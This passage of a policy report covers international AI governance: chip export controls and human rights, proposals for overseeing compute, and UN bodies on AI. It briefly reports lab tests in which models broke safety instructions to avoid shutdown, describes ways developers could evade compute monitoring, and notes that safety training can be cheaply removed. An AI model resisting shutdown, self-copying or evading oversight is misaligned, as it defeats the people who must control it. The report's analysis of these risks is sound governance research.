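3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Human control is an attractive principle for joining the two framings because both already use it. Human rights lawyers want an official to be able to overrule an automated decision to deny someone a benefit, and safety researchers want operators to be able to stop a model that is copying itself to other computers. The second and third guardrails are also close to what rights groups requested in Brussels, which was independent assessors and more information about models.

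The principle leaves open which humans should be in control and what they may do with that control. Officials had full control of Australia's Robodebt scheme and could have stopped it at any time. A government that uses facial recognition to track its opponents also controls its system, and would satisfy the first guardrail if the software worked. The announcement does not mention human rights, discrimination or remedies. The fourth guardrail refers to harm in general but offers no way to decide whether a government is itself one of the bad actors.

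Rights law could supply that missing limit without a separate chapter. Negotiators could define reportable incidents to include serious breaches of fundamental rights as well as loss of control, as the EU's code already does. They could also allow independent experts to examine how governments use frontier models, but this would be much harder to achieve because governments have repeatedly excluded their security services from AI agreements.

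The compact would face obstacles even without any mention of rights. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which required nothing of them, but the United States rejected a Paris statement that required little more. Britain complained in 2025 that the Paris text lacked practical clarity, and the compact is open to the same objection because the four guardrails do not yet include a threshold, a test or a penalty. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these may fill some of the gaps.

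Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Yet according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. In the meantime, the institute drafting standards for other countries depends on companies' willingness to let it test their models.

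## Chip export controls and oversight of computing power

Training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips, so a government that controls their supply has more leverage over developers than a safety institute that needs their consent. The United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022, mainly to hold back China, and some researchers want to build on such controls to create an international system for overseeing dangerous training. American export law also treats human rights as a reason to refuse a sale. The same agency therefore administers both a rights-based rule and a control on frontier computing, which makes it easier to see how the two affect each other.

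### How a chip export control works

The agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. A company that wants to sell chips abroad has to answer four questions:

1. Item. Is the product on the Bureau's control list? The list includes chips above certain performance levels and computers that contain them.
2. Destination. Does the receiving country require a licence? China does, along with other countries under a US arms embargo.
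3. End user and end use. Who will receive the chips, and what for? A sale to a friendly country can still need a licence if the buyer has a Chinese parent company or appears on the Entity List, the Bureau's register of organisations that need special permission to receive American goods.
4. Licence. If a licence is necessary, will officials grant it, attach conditions or refuse? For some buyers they start from a presumption of refusal.

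The rules also cover many chips made in Taiwan, because they apply to certain foreign products made with American technology and software. A Chinese company can't avoid them by ordering through a subsidiary in Ireland. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates the restriction on such subsidiaries to November 2023 and reports that the Bureau confirmed it in May 2026.

A rule in the Federal Register (2026) lets officials consider some chip sales to China if total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of shipments to American customers. The buyer must also screen the people who use the chips remotely.

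Computing power suits export controls and oversight better than data and algorithms do, because those are much easier to copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can notice, suppliers can withhold chips, and officials can use the number of operations in a training run as a rough guide to a model's ability.

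Few companies can make AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The most important companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling helps a buyer only briefly, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

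### Human rights as a ground for refusing exports

In October 2019, three years before the chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security used export controls against AI companies on human rights grounds. Its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named 28 Chinese organisations. According to WorldECR (2019), they were the public security bureau of the Xinjiang region, 18 local bureaus, one institute and eight companies, and the grounds included surveillance of Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The companies included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Then commerce secretary Wilbur Ross said the decision would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

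Baker McKenzie's *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities Associated with Human Rights Violations* describes the additions as apparently the first time the Bureau of Industry and Security had listed companies over abuses that did not otherwise involve goods subject to American export rules. The Entity List existed to protect national security and foreign policy interests (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019), so officials had to treat the abuses as a foreign policy matter.

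In 2023 the Bureau made "protecting human rights worldwide" an explicit ground for listing, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023). It then listed 11 organisations in Burma, China, Nicaragua and Russia. JD Supra reports that supplying them with any item subject to American export rules requires a licence, with a presumption of refusal.

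The United States also sought support abroad through the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, which it launched at the first Summit for Democracy in 2021. In March 2023 the participating states endorsed a code of conduct on keeping goods from users who might commit serious abuses with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) describes the code as voluntary and non-binding, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) found that the only products it named were surveillance technologies. But the 24 members listed in Thompson Hine's *Summit for Democracy Subscribing States Issue Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) include the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are four of the five places that dominate the chip supply chain. The fifth, Taiwan, is not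 a member. The other four have accepted, at least politically, that protecting rights can justify refusing an export.

The EU has put a similar idea into binding law. Article 5 of its 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, applies to cyber-surveillance products that are not on the EU's control list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn it that a buyer may use such a product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If an exporter's own checks reveal that a buyer intends such a use, it must tell the authorities. Article 5 would rarely apply to AI chips, though, because it covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance.

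### Whether rights drove the chip rules

In its October 2022 chip rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) also cited human rights, explaining that advanced chips and supercomputers could contribute to "weapons of mass destruction, military modernization, and human rights abuses".

The design of the rules suggests that human rights were a secondary reason for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set controls according to the type of chip and its use in supercomputers or chipmaking. A Chinese weather laboratory with no connection to repression could need a licence, while a police force that was not on the Entity List could still buy weaker chips capable of facial recognition. A rule written mainly to prevent abuse would start from the buyer's conduct, as the 2019 listings did. The concern about surveillance appears sincere,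 since American officials had already acted on it, but the 2022 controls would probably have been much the same without the reference to human rights.

Later rules extended the controls in some ways, eased them in others, and gave other reasons for them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for exports to companies based in an embargoed country, or with a parent company in one, wherever they operated, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A year later it made exports to approved foreign data centres easier. The Bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) gave responsible use of advanced chips as an aim, and the Bureau mentioned access to healthcare, education and food among the possible benefits of AI.

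The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to the concerns of people who fear catastrophe. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers who accepted safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

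### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Under export controls on physical chips, a Chinese company could still rent computing power from a data centre in another country. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country, including China. An exporter anywhere in the world now needs a licence for advanced American chips if it knows they will go to such a data centre. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Centres that already served them have 90 days to obtain a licence.

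The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for training AI, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year to complete the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The rule therefore affects customers with much less computing power than a frontier developer. It also adds together the chips in data centres that operate as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading them across linked sites.

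The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might divert them, but it exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. It also repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule protects national security and stops companies from getting around existing restrictions, but doesn't mention human rights. Human rights also had little to do with the politics. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026)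 reports that in early December Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

Listing companies on human rights grounds still somewhat limits their access to frontier computing. Under the conditions for chip sales to China, buyers must keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gives as an example those barred under the part of the regulations that contains the Entity List. An AI developer that remains on the list because of surveillance in Xinjiang should therefore be unable to rent the chips from another Chinese company. In this case, chip controls use a list of barred users supplied by a rights measure, although that measure was never meant to prevent a catastrophe.

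### Proposals to oversee training

Existing controls decide who receives chips but do little to make the recipients train models safely. Belfield proposes four institutions that would use access to chips as an incentive:

1. Domestic regulation. Companies would notify their government before a large training run, assess its risks, protect the model against theft and submit it for independent tests. Governments could eventually require approval before training or release.
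2. An International AI Agency. It would set common safety standards, check compliance and help countries share in the benefits of AI.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant.
4. A joint project. The United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training together in secure facilities.

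The institutions would reinforce each other. A country that wanted chips would have to regulate its developers, and the agency's inspectors would check that it did. Belfield would start with a registry that records each advanced chip from factory to destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin, and auditors could later make random visits to check the chips' locations against the registry.

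*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop dangerous training altogether. It combines a registry and customer checks with limits built into the hardware. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, or work only while its owner held a valid licence. An expert panel would regularly revise the limit on training, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power.

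Belfield's agency would allow frontier development under supervision, which is useful if testers can recognise a dangerous model in time. Al Ramiah and colleagues think tests cannot find every danger and prefer to restrict training in advance. Both proposals depend on a close link between computing power and capability, and Belfield accepts that a breakthrough in algorithms or in training across scattered sites would weaken the case for regulating computing power.

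### Which tools governments could use now

Ansari compared 20 hardware-related mechanisms in April 2026, rating them by how much engineering each still needed. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version exists and a secure one does not. The main results were:

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Export controls, physical inspections, cloud billing records, rough monitoring of electricity use, reporting of large training runs |
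| Near term | Customer identification, chip registries, location checks by software |
| Needs research | Secure counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Joint approval of training by several parties, bandwidth limits built into chips |

Location checks are among the most promising methods. A trusted server sends a coded request to a chip and times the response. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip in Shanghai cannot respond to a server in Frankfurt as quickly as a chip in the next building. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years.

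The tools that would give an international treaty the strongest assurance are mostly the least mature. Leading chip companies could take between 18 months and four years to develop secure counters, and it could take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in early 2027, a treaty could not rely on them until mid-2032 at the earliest. By then China might make more of its own advanced chips, which would leave the countries that now control production with less power to demand such features.

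Developers can already evade the simpler oversight tools. Software can identify AI training from a data centre's activity with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A developer could divide a training job among several providers so that none sees a large run. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier models.

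A government that owns the chips can also attack their hardware limits in its own laboratories. Ansari would require that tampering leave evidence, much as nuclear inspectors do, instead of expecting a chip to withstand every attack. Altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a powerful state. A hidden flaw inserted at the factory could affect all of them at once, so inspectors would need to examine production too.

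### Privacy in customer checks and monitoring

A chip registry mostly records objects and companies, so it poses little threat to anyone's privacy. Records of who uses the chips are more sensitive. An applicant for a licence to sell chips to China must list remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company is in one of those places. If such a list leaked, it could expose an independent newsroom in Belarus that was renting computing power without the government's knowledge. Monitoring what customers do with the chips could reveal medical data or unpublished research.

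Human rights law permits some of this, subject to its usual tests. Preventing a biological attack is clearly a legitimate aim, so most disputes would be about how much information the authorities need.

The best reply to the privacy objection is to collect less data. Cloud companies already track how many hours customers use each chip, and they could alert a regulator only when someone approached a threshold, without examining any data or code. Belfield describes a check that reveals even less, only whether a chip is in use. An auditor sends coded requests to randomly selected chips, and a chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Belfield would also limit oversight to the most advanced AI chips, which make up about one in 400,000 of all chips, so nobody would need to monitor phones or home computers.

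This reply works for small customers but does not fully remove the conflict. An auditor who knows only that thousands of chips are busy can't tell whether they are training a prohibited model or running a climate simulation. Providers would have to share information about their customers to catch a job divided among several of them. Ansari regards perfect privacy and perfect verification as incompatible. Secure areas on a chip may eventually let a developer prove a fact about its training without disclosing the data, but the versions available in April did not work across the many chips that a frontier training run needs.

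Regulators could accept some loss of confidentiality in a few very large training runs and leave smaller customers alone. The companies behind those runs have trade secrets to protect, but a personal privacy claim would usually be weaker there than in a search of an individual's files. People whose data the companies used for training would still need protection.

### Power over other countries' chips

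Remote controls on chips could give a few governments exceptional power. In one proposed scheme, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Whoever renewed the licences could slow another country's research, businesses or public services by withholding renewal during an unrelated dispute. Ansari also reports concerns that oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry and that established AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors.

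Defenders of off-switches can reply that several governments should share the decision. One design would require all or a majority of a chosen group to approve certain uses of the chips. The designers could publish the controlling processor's code and circuits so that other countries could check for hidden commands. These changes would make abuse harder, but nobody has worked out in detail the institution that would make the decisions. A unanimous rule would also let one hostile government block harmless training everywhere.

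The IAEA is a less threatening precedent, because it inspects nuclear facilities but cannot switch them off. An AI agency that could only inspect would be slower to stop a dangerous run, but many governments would find it easier to accept. If states did want remote enforcement, they could draw on human rights law for safeguards that engineers tend to leave out, including published criteria, a warning before a shutdown and a quick appeal to an independent body. An emergency exception could let officials act first and justify the decision afterwards.

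### Countries without access to advanced chips

Countries with little computing power have a different complaint, that controls keep them from sharing in scientific progress. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Only 30 countries had public cloud regions with the specialised chips needed for AI.

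The complaint has a basis in human rights law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes a similar right. But these texts do not entitle a government to buy a particular chip, and the United States has never ratified the covenant. A country refused chips would have a good argument about fairness, but probably no court could order the sale.

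Under the November 2026 rule, a qualifying American-owned company can receive advanced chips in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. Washington can argue that American companies are easier for it to supervise, but the rule still unfairly disadvantages Malaysian firms with excellent security.

Belfield acknowledges that a Secure Chips Agreement could create an "unfair divide" between countries that are allowed to have the technology and those that are not. One reply is that a country could gain access by meeting common safety standards, whereas export controls offered China no such route until the licensing policy of January 2026 opened a narrow one. The agency would also have a duty to promote access, for example by helping countries build skills and computing infrastructure. A French government commission had already proposed a €500 million fund for public interest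 AI and a "1% AI" scheme to finance computing in developing countries.

These promises would be more convincing if the agreement made them binding, because wealthy members could otherwise enforce the restrictions and neglect the benefits. Governments could reserve a share of computing time for public health or climate research in poorer countries, and a country that met the safety standards could have a right to a licence decision within a fixed period.

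Gomes would emphasize models more than chips. Countries that can't train their own models can download open-weight ones, and Gomes wants safeguards in the hardware that runs them, partly because strict controls push activity out of sight, in Gomes's view. US prosecutors dismantled one network that had smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

Smugglers get some chips past export controls, but the controls can still slow a rival by making the supply smaller and more expensive. The hardware safeguards that would make open models safer are largely unfinished. Researchers removed a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Sharing a capable model before the safeguards exist would widen access immediately but could help someone planning an attack. For now, it is safer to offer supervised computing time for the most dangerous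 capabilities and open weights for less capable models.

### Whether human rights law obstructs compute governance

Human rights law has rarely dealt with compute governance. The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious American attempt to control compute worldwide, drew protests from industry and allied governments. Earlier attempts at inspection met similar resistance. Belfield recalls that the Soviet Union objected to arms inspections on its territory and that American drug companies lobbied against checks under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect trade secrets. The national security exemption in the Council of Europe's AI treaty would let many governments keep chip controls outside the treaty's scope.

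There is also little sign that surveillance cases have displaced chip cases, or the reverse, although the Bureau handles both and they could compete for its staff. It made human rights an express ground for listing in March 2023 and extended the chip controls that October. The chip controls have expanded unevenly since 2022, and the main interruption was the change of policy on the AI Diffusion Rule.

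Human rights will matter more if governments adopt stronger proposals, such as customer monitoring and remote shutdown. Export controls mostly bind companies, but these measures could affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Shared control, guaranteed access and limits on data collection would make some enforcement slower or less certain, but they would also answer objections that could keep countries out of an agreement. No such agreement exists, so no government has yet faced this trade-off.

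The Bureau is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Rights groups could ask it to limit how long companies keep customers' details and which agencies may see them, without asking it to change the threshold.

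## United Nations bodies and the question of who takes part

A handful of governments control the supply of advanced chips and can withhold them from others. The United Nations (UN) gives almost every government a place in its discussions of AI, but it controls no comparable resource. Its Security Council can bind members, though the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The other UN bodies rely on recommendations, research and debate, and much of their work on AI concerns human rights or economic development. Their record helps to show whether rights language attracts or repels the states whose cooperation on catastrophic risk matters most.

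### The bodies and their powers

| Body or text | Who takes part | Task | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | 193 states adopted it | Sets principles and suggests policies | Not binding |
| Human Rights Council | 47 elected states | Passes resolutions, appoints investigators | Not binding |
| High Commissioner for Human Rights | UN officials | Reports on abuses, advises governments | Advice only |
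| General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI (2024) | All 193 UN members | Set shared aims | Not binding |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | All UN members | Sets digital goals; promised the Panel and the Dialogue | Political commitment |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2025) | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Reviews research every year | May not prescribe policy |
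| Global Dialogue on AI Governance (2025) | All UN members, with companies, academics and campaigners | Meets for up to two days a year | Co-chairs' summary |

The most detailed text is the Recommendation from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. It opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and says a human should make the final decision where the result could be irreversible or a matter of life and death. That rule could apply to some extreme risks, but the text has no tests or thresholds for frontier models. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

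In 2021, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until safeguards exist. Governments never agreed to one. The United States stopped taking part in the Human Rights Council in February 2025, while China holds a seat.

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI without a vote. The United States led the first, which called on states to stop using AI systems they cannot operate in line with human rights law. China led the second, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and neither country opposed the other's text.

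The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) created the Panel and the Dialogue. No country may have more than two experts on the Panel, and the United States and China have two each. The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The resolution lists seven topics for the Dialogue, including human rights and "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI.

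Negotiators had worked from a June 2025 draft with the same title, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). Its entry on capacity consisted of the words "capacity gaps". In the last two months of talks, they expanded the text on development, adding computing power, skills and access to applications for developing countries, and a new entry on open-source software and open models. The entries on rights and safety barely changed and lost no text.

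The Assembly provided no new money for the Panel or the Dialogue. Their staff support must come from existing resources, and the UN invites voluntary donations, so they could compete with the High Commissioner's office for funding and staff. Groups that contributed to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* wanted governments to strengthen that office's advisory services. There is no sign so far that the office has lost staff to either body.

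A more serious limit is that both new bodies may consider only civilian AI. The UN General Assembly's separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI. Raustiala and Victor predicted that negotiators would use clauses like these to keep regimes apart. The division suits welfare software but is a poor fit for frontier models, because armies and hospitals can use the same one.

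### What the Panel reported

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired work on the EU's code of practice, leads the Panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The Panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July. A comprehensive report is due in 2027.

Extreme risk is prominent in it. The experts warn that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and they cite laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Their claims about biological weapons are more cautious. Studies show that AI is reducing the expertise an attacker needs, but the experts think the extent of the danger is poorly understood.

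Development takes up more of the report than either human rights or extreme risk. Of its eight main findings, three concern unequal access to AI and what countries need to benefit from it. One concerns human rights, and another concerns AI agents, including the danger of losing control of them. The other three cover the measurement of capabilities, the concentration of the industry and the spread of falsehoods.

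The human rights finding covers surveillance and discrimination, but discusses children at greatest length. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The experts also see promise in human rights impact assessments and point to a practical method based on more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities.

Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. This strengthens the case for testing models in many languages, which would serve both rights and safety.

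The Panel's mandate restricts what it can do about extreme risk. The experts left out chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Ministers can learn from the report that methods of control are lacking, but it contains no proposal for a testing requirement or a limit on training.

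### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) had described the central question as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm.

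António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, addressed both concerns in his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods of verifying risks. He also called human rights non-negotiable, proposed a pledge on child safety and promised a plan for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power.

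The organisers gave safety and human rights separate thematic sessions, so neither displaced the other. Two more sessions covered AI's opportunities and the divide between countries. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is some of the best evidence available on what competes with safety for governments' attention at the UN, and it suggests that development does so more than rights.

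The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later identified. These areas, which do not include extreme risk, are AI's promise for development, the divide in infrastructure and skills, human rights (particularly the protection of children), and the need for international cooperation.

The omission does not show crowding out, because the co-chairs were recording points on which governments agreed, and the country with the most frontier developers rejects global governance of AI altogether. Removing the session on human rights would not have changed that. Some participants in a Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the Panel's report had widened the UN's agenda from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks too abstract.

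The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its next co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities. The General Assembly can then decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue during the session that opens in September 2027.

### The call for red lines

In September 2025, before she joined the Panel, Ressa announced a more ambitious proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly. More than 200 public figures signed it, including several Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists such as Bengio. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it to do, with strong means of enforcement.

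The call warned of both engineered pandemics and systematic human rights violations. The organisers' examples of possible red lines included mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that passes itself off as a person. They also included AI control of nuclear weapons, help with weapons of mass destruction, and systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot switch off.

A mixed list of bans can bring together campaigners who would otherwise work separately, but the bans would bind different actors. A ban on mass surveillance requires governments to restrain their own police, while a ban on self-copying systems mainly restrains developers. A government could therefore want the ban on self-copying systems but refuse the one on surveillance. If negotiators treated the list as a single package, the surveillance ban could prevent a deal on loss of control.

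Governments have not tested this. Two days after the launch, the United States used a Security Council debate to oppose international governance of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* contrasts this position with the support of other countries. By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the signatories wanted or adopted the catastrophic items separately, so there is little reason to blame the rights items for the failure.

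Campaigners tried again in Geneva. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, they wanted the summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The co-chairs' four areas of agreement contain no such ban.

### Where Washington and Beijing prefer to work

The United States let the General Assembly create the Panel by consensus in August 2025, but its position had hardened by February 2026, when it demanded a recorded vote on the 40 experts. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

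The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the debate, in which the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach". She urged the UN to concentrate on its "core missions" and named human rights as one of them. She objected to UN involvement in a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition, so dropping every reference to rights would not have answered her objection.

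Later that month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By June the position had softened slightly. The United States still opposed global standards but had some interest in cooperating on harms that had already appeared, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). It attended the Dialogue in July, where a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

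The United States prefers groups whose membership it can choose. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after a second summit in June 2026. The United States can offer these partners money and a place in the supply chain, and many of them want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. In return, the United States gains secure supplies and allies who favour rapid growth.

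China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) calls the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. A universal forum gives China a large audience of developing countries that also put capacity first, and China cannot be excluded from it as it can from a group of American allies. According to CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, China's model of cooperation between states leaves no role for civil society, though the Dialogue allows campaigners to take part.

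China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that the organisation and the UN Dialogue should reinforce each other. Participants in the Brookings discussion were more sceptical, noting that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones and had made no clear commitments.

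Both powers are forum shopping, choosing venues according to the results they expect. Neither has used a new venue to escape stricter rules, because the UN bodies impose none. There is also little regime shifting so far, because Pax Silica deals with supply chains and the Chinese organisation is too new to have written competing rules.

Smaller states are joining several groups at once. Costa Rica helped lead the talks that created the Panel, and El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue, yet both joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Kazakhstan joined it too, and the following month its president attended China's AI conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). This is sensible for a country with no frontier industry, since it cannot know which group will provide chips, training or a say in the rules.

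### Whether rights language keeps China out

An agreement on catastrophic risk has to include the states where companies build frontier models. In 2025, American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the world's 107 notable AI models, according to the United Nations panel's report. The two countries also have most of the world's AI computing power. An agreement would miss a large part of frontier development without China and most of it without the United States.

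Rights language could get in the way by keeping China out, or by becoming so weak that China can accept it without changing anything. So far the UN's experience supports the second worry more than the first. China adopted the UNESCO Recommendation, including its passages against social scoring and mass surveillance, and it supports a Dialogue that lists human rights among its topics. It also takes the lead on some rights questions. At the Human Rights Council in July 2025, it spoke for more than 70 countries on using AI to improve accessibility, according to Xinhua's *China speaks for over 70 countries on promoting accessibility through AI* (2025).

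None of this has required China to restrain its security services, which have used facial recognition, predictive policing and compulsory phone software against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The emphasis in Geneva on children follows a similar pattern. Protecting children from AI is urgent, and it is also a rights issue that governments can discuss without having to defend their own police.

Broad participation would be harder to achieve in an agreement with binding duties. During the talks on the Council of Europe's treaty, the United States reportedly wanted, among other things, to use human rights limits on security services to keep China from joining. Negotiators who want China in an agreement on frontier models could leave such limits to other treaties and start with a narrow subject, such as having countries warn each other about dangerous incidents. People at the Brookings discussion thought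 the UN would achieve little of substance without this kind of issue-by-issue cooperation between the United States and China.

A narrow treaty that required governments to monitor data centres but set no limits on the use of the records could help a repressive state. Negotiators could add such limits without first settling every dispute about surveillance.

### Risse's trilemma

Mathias Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, explains the deadlock through three conditions that he thinks AI regulation must meet together if it is to serve human rights:

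1. Governance reach. The regulator can make rules for the main developers and users of AI and enforce them.
2. Technological power. Much of the frontier development, computing power and data is within the regulator's jurisdiction.
3. Rights commitment. Human rights constrain both the state and the market, even when this is inconvenient for them.

China, the United States and the EU, the three main powers, each meet at most two of the conditions. China has reach and technological power, but the needs of the Communist Party override its data protection laws. The United States has the most technological power but no comprehensive federal privacy law, and President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order requiring developers to share safety test results. The EU has the strongest commitment to rights but builds few frontier models, so it regulates systems whose design it does not fully control.

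Risse concedes that this is not strictly a trilemma, because one government could in principle meet all three conditions. He keeps the word mainly because countries outside the three blocs have to decide how closely to align with each, and every choice has drawbacks. Buying Chinese systems, for example, can bring in surveillance tools with few built-in protections, while following European law gives a country little influence over how American companies train their models.

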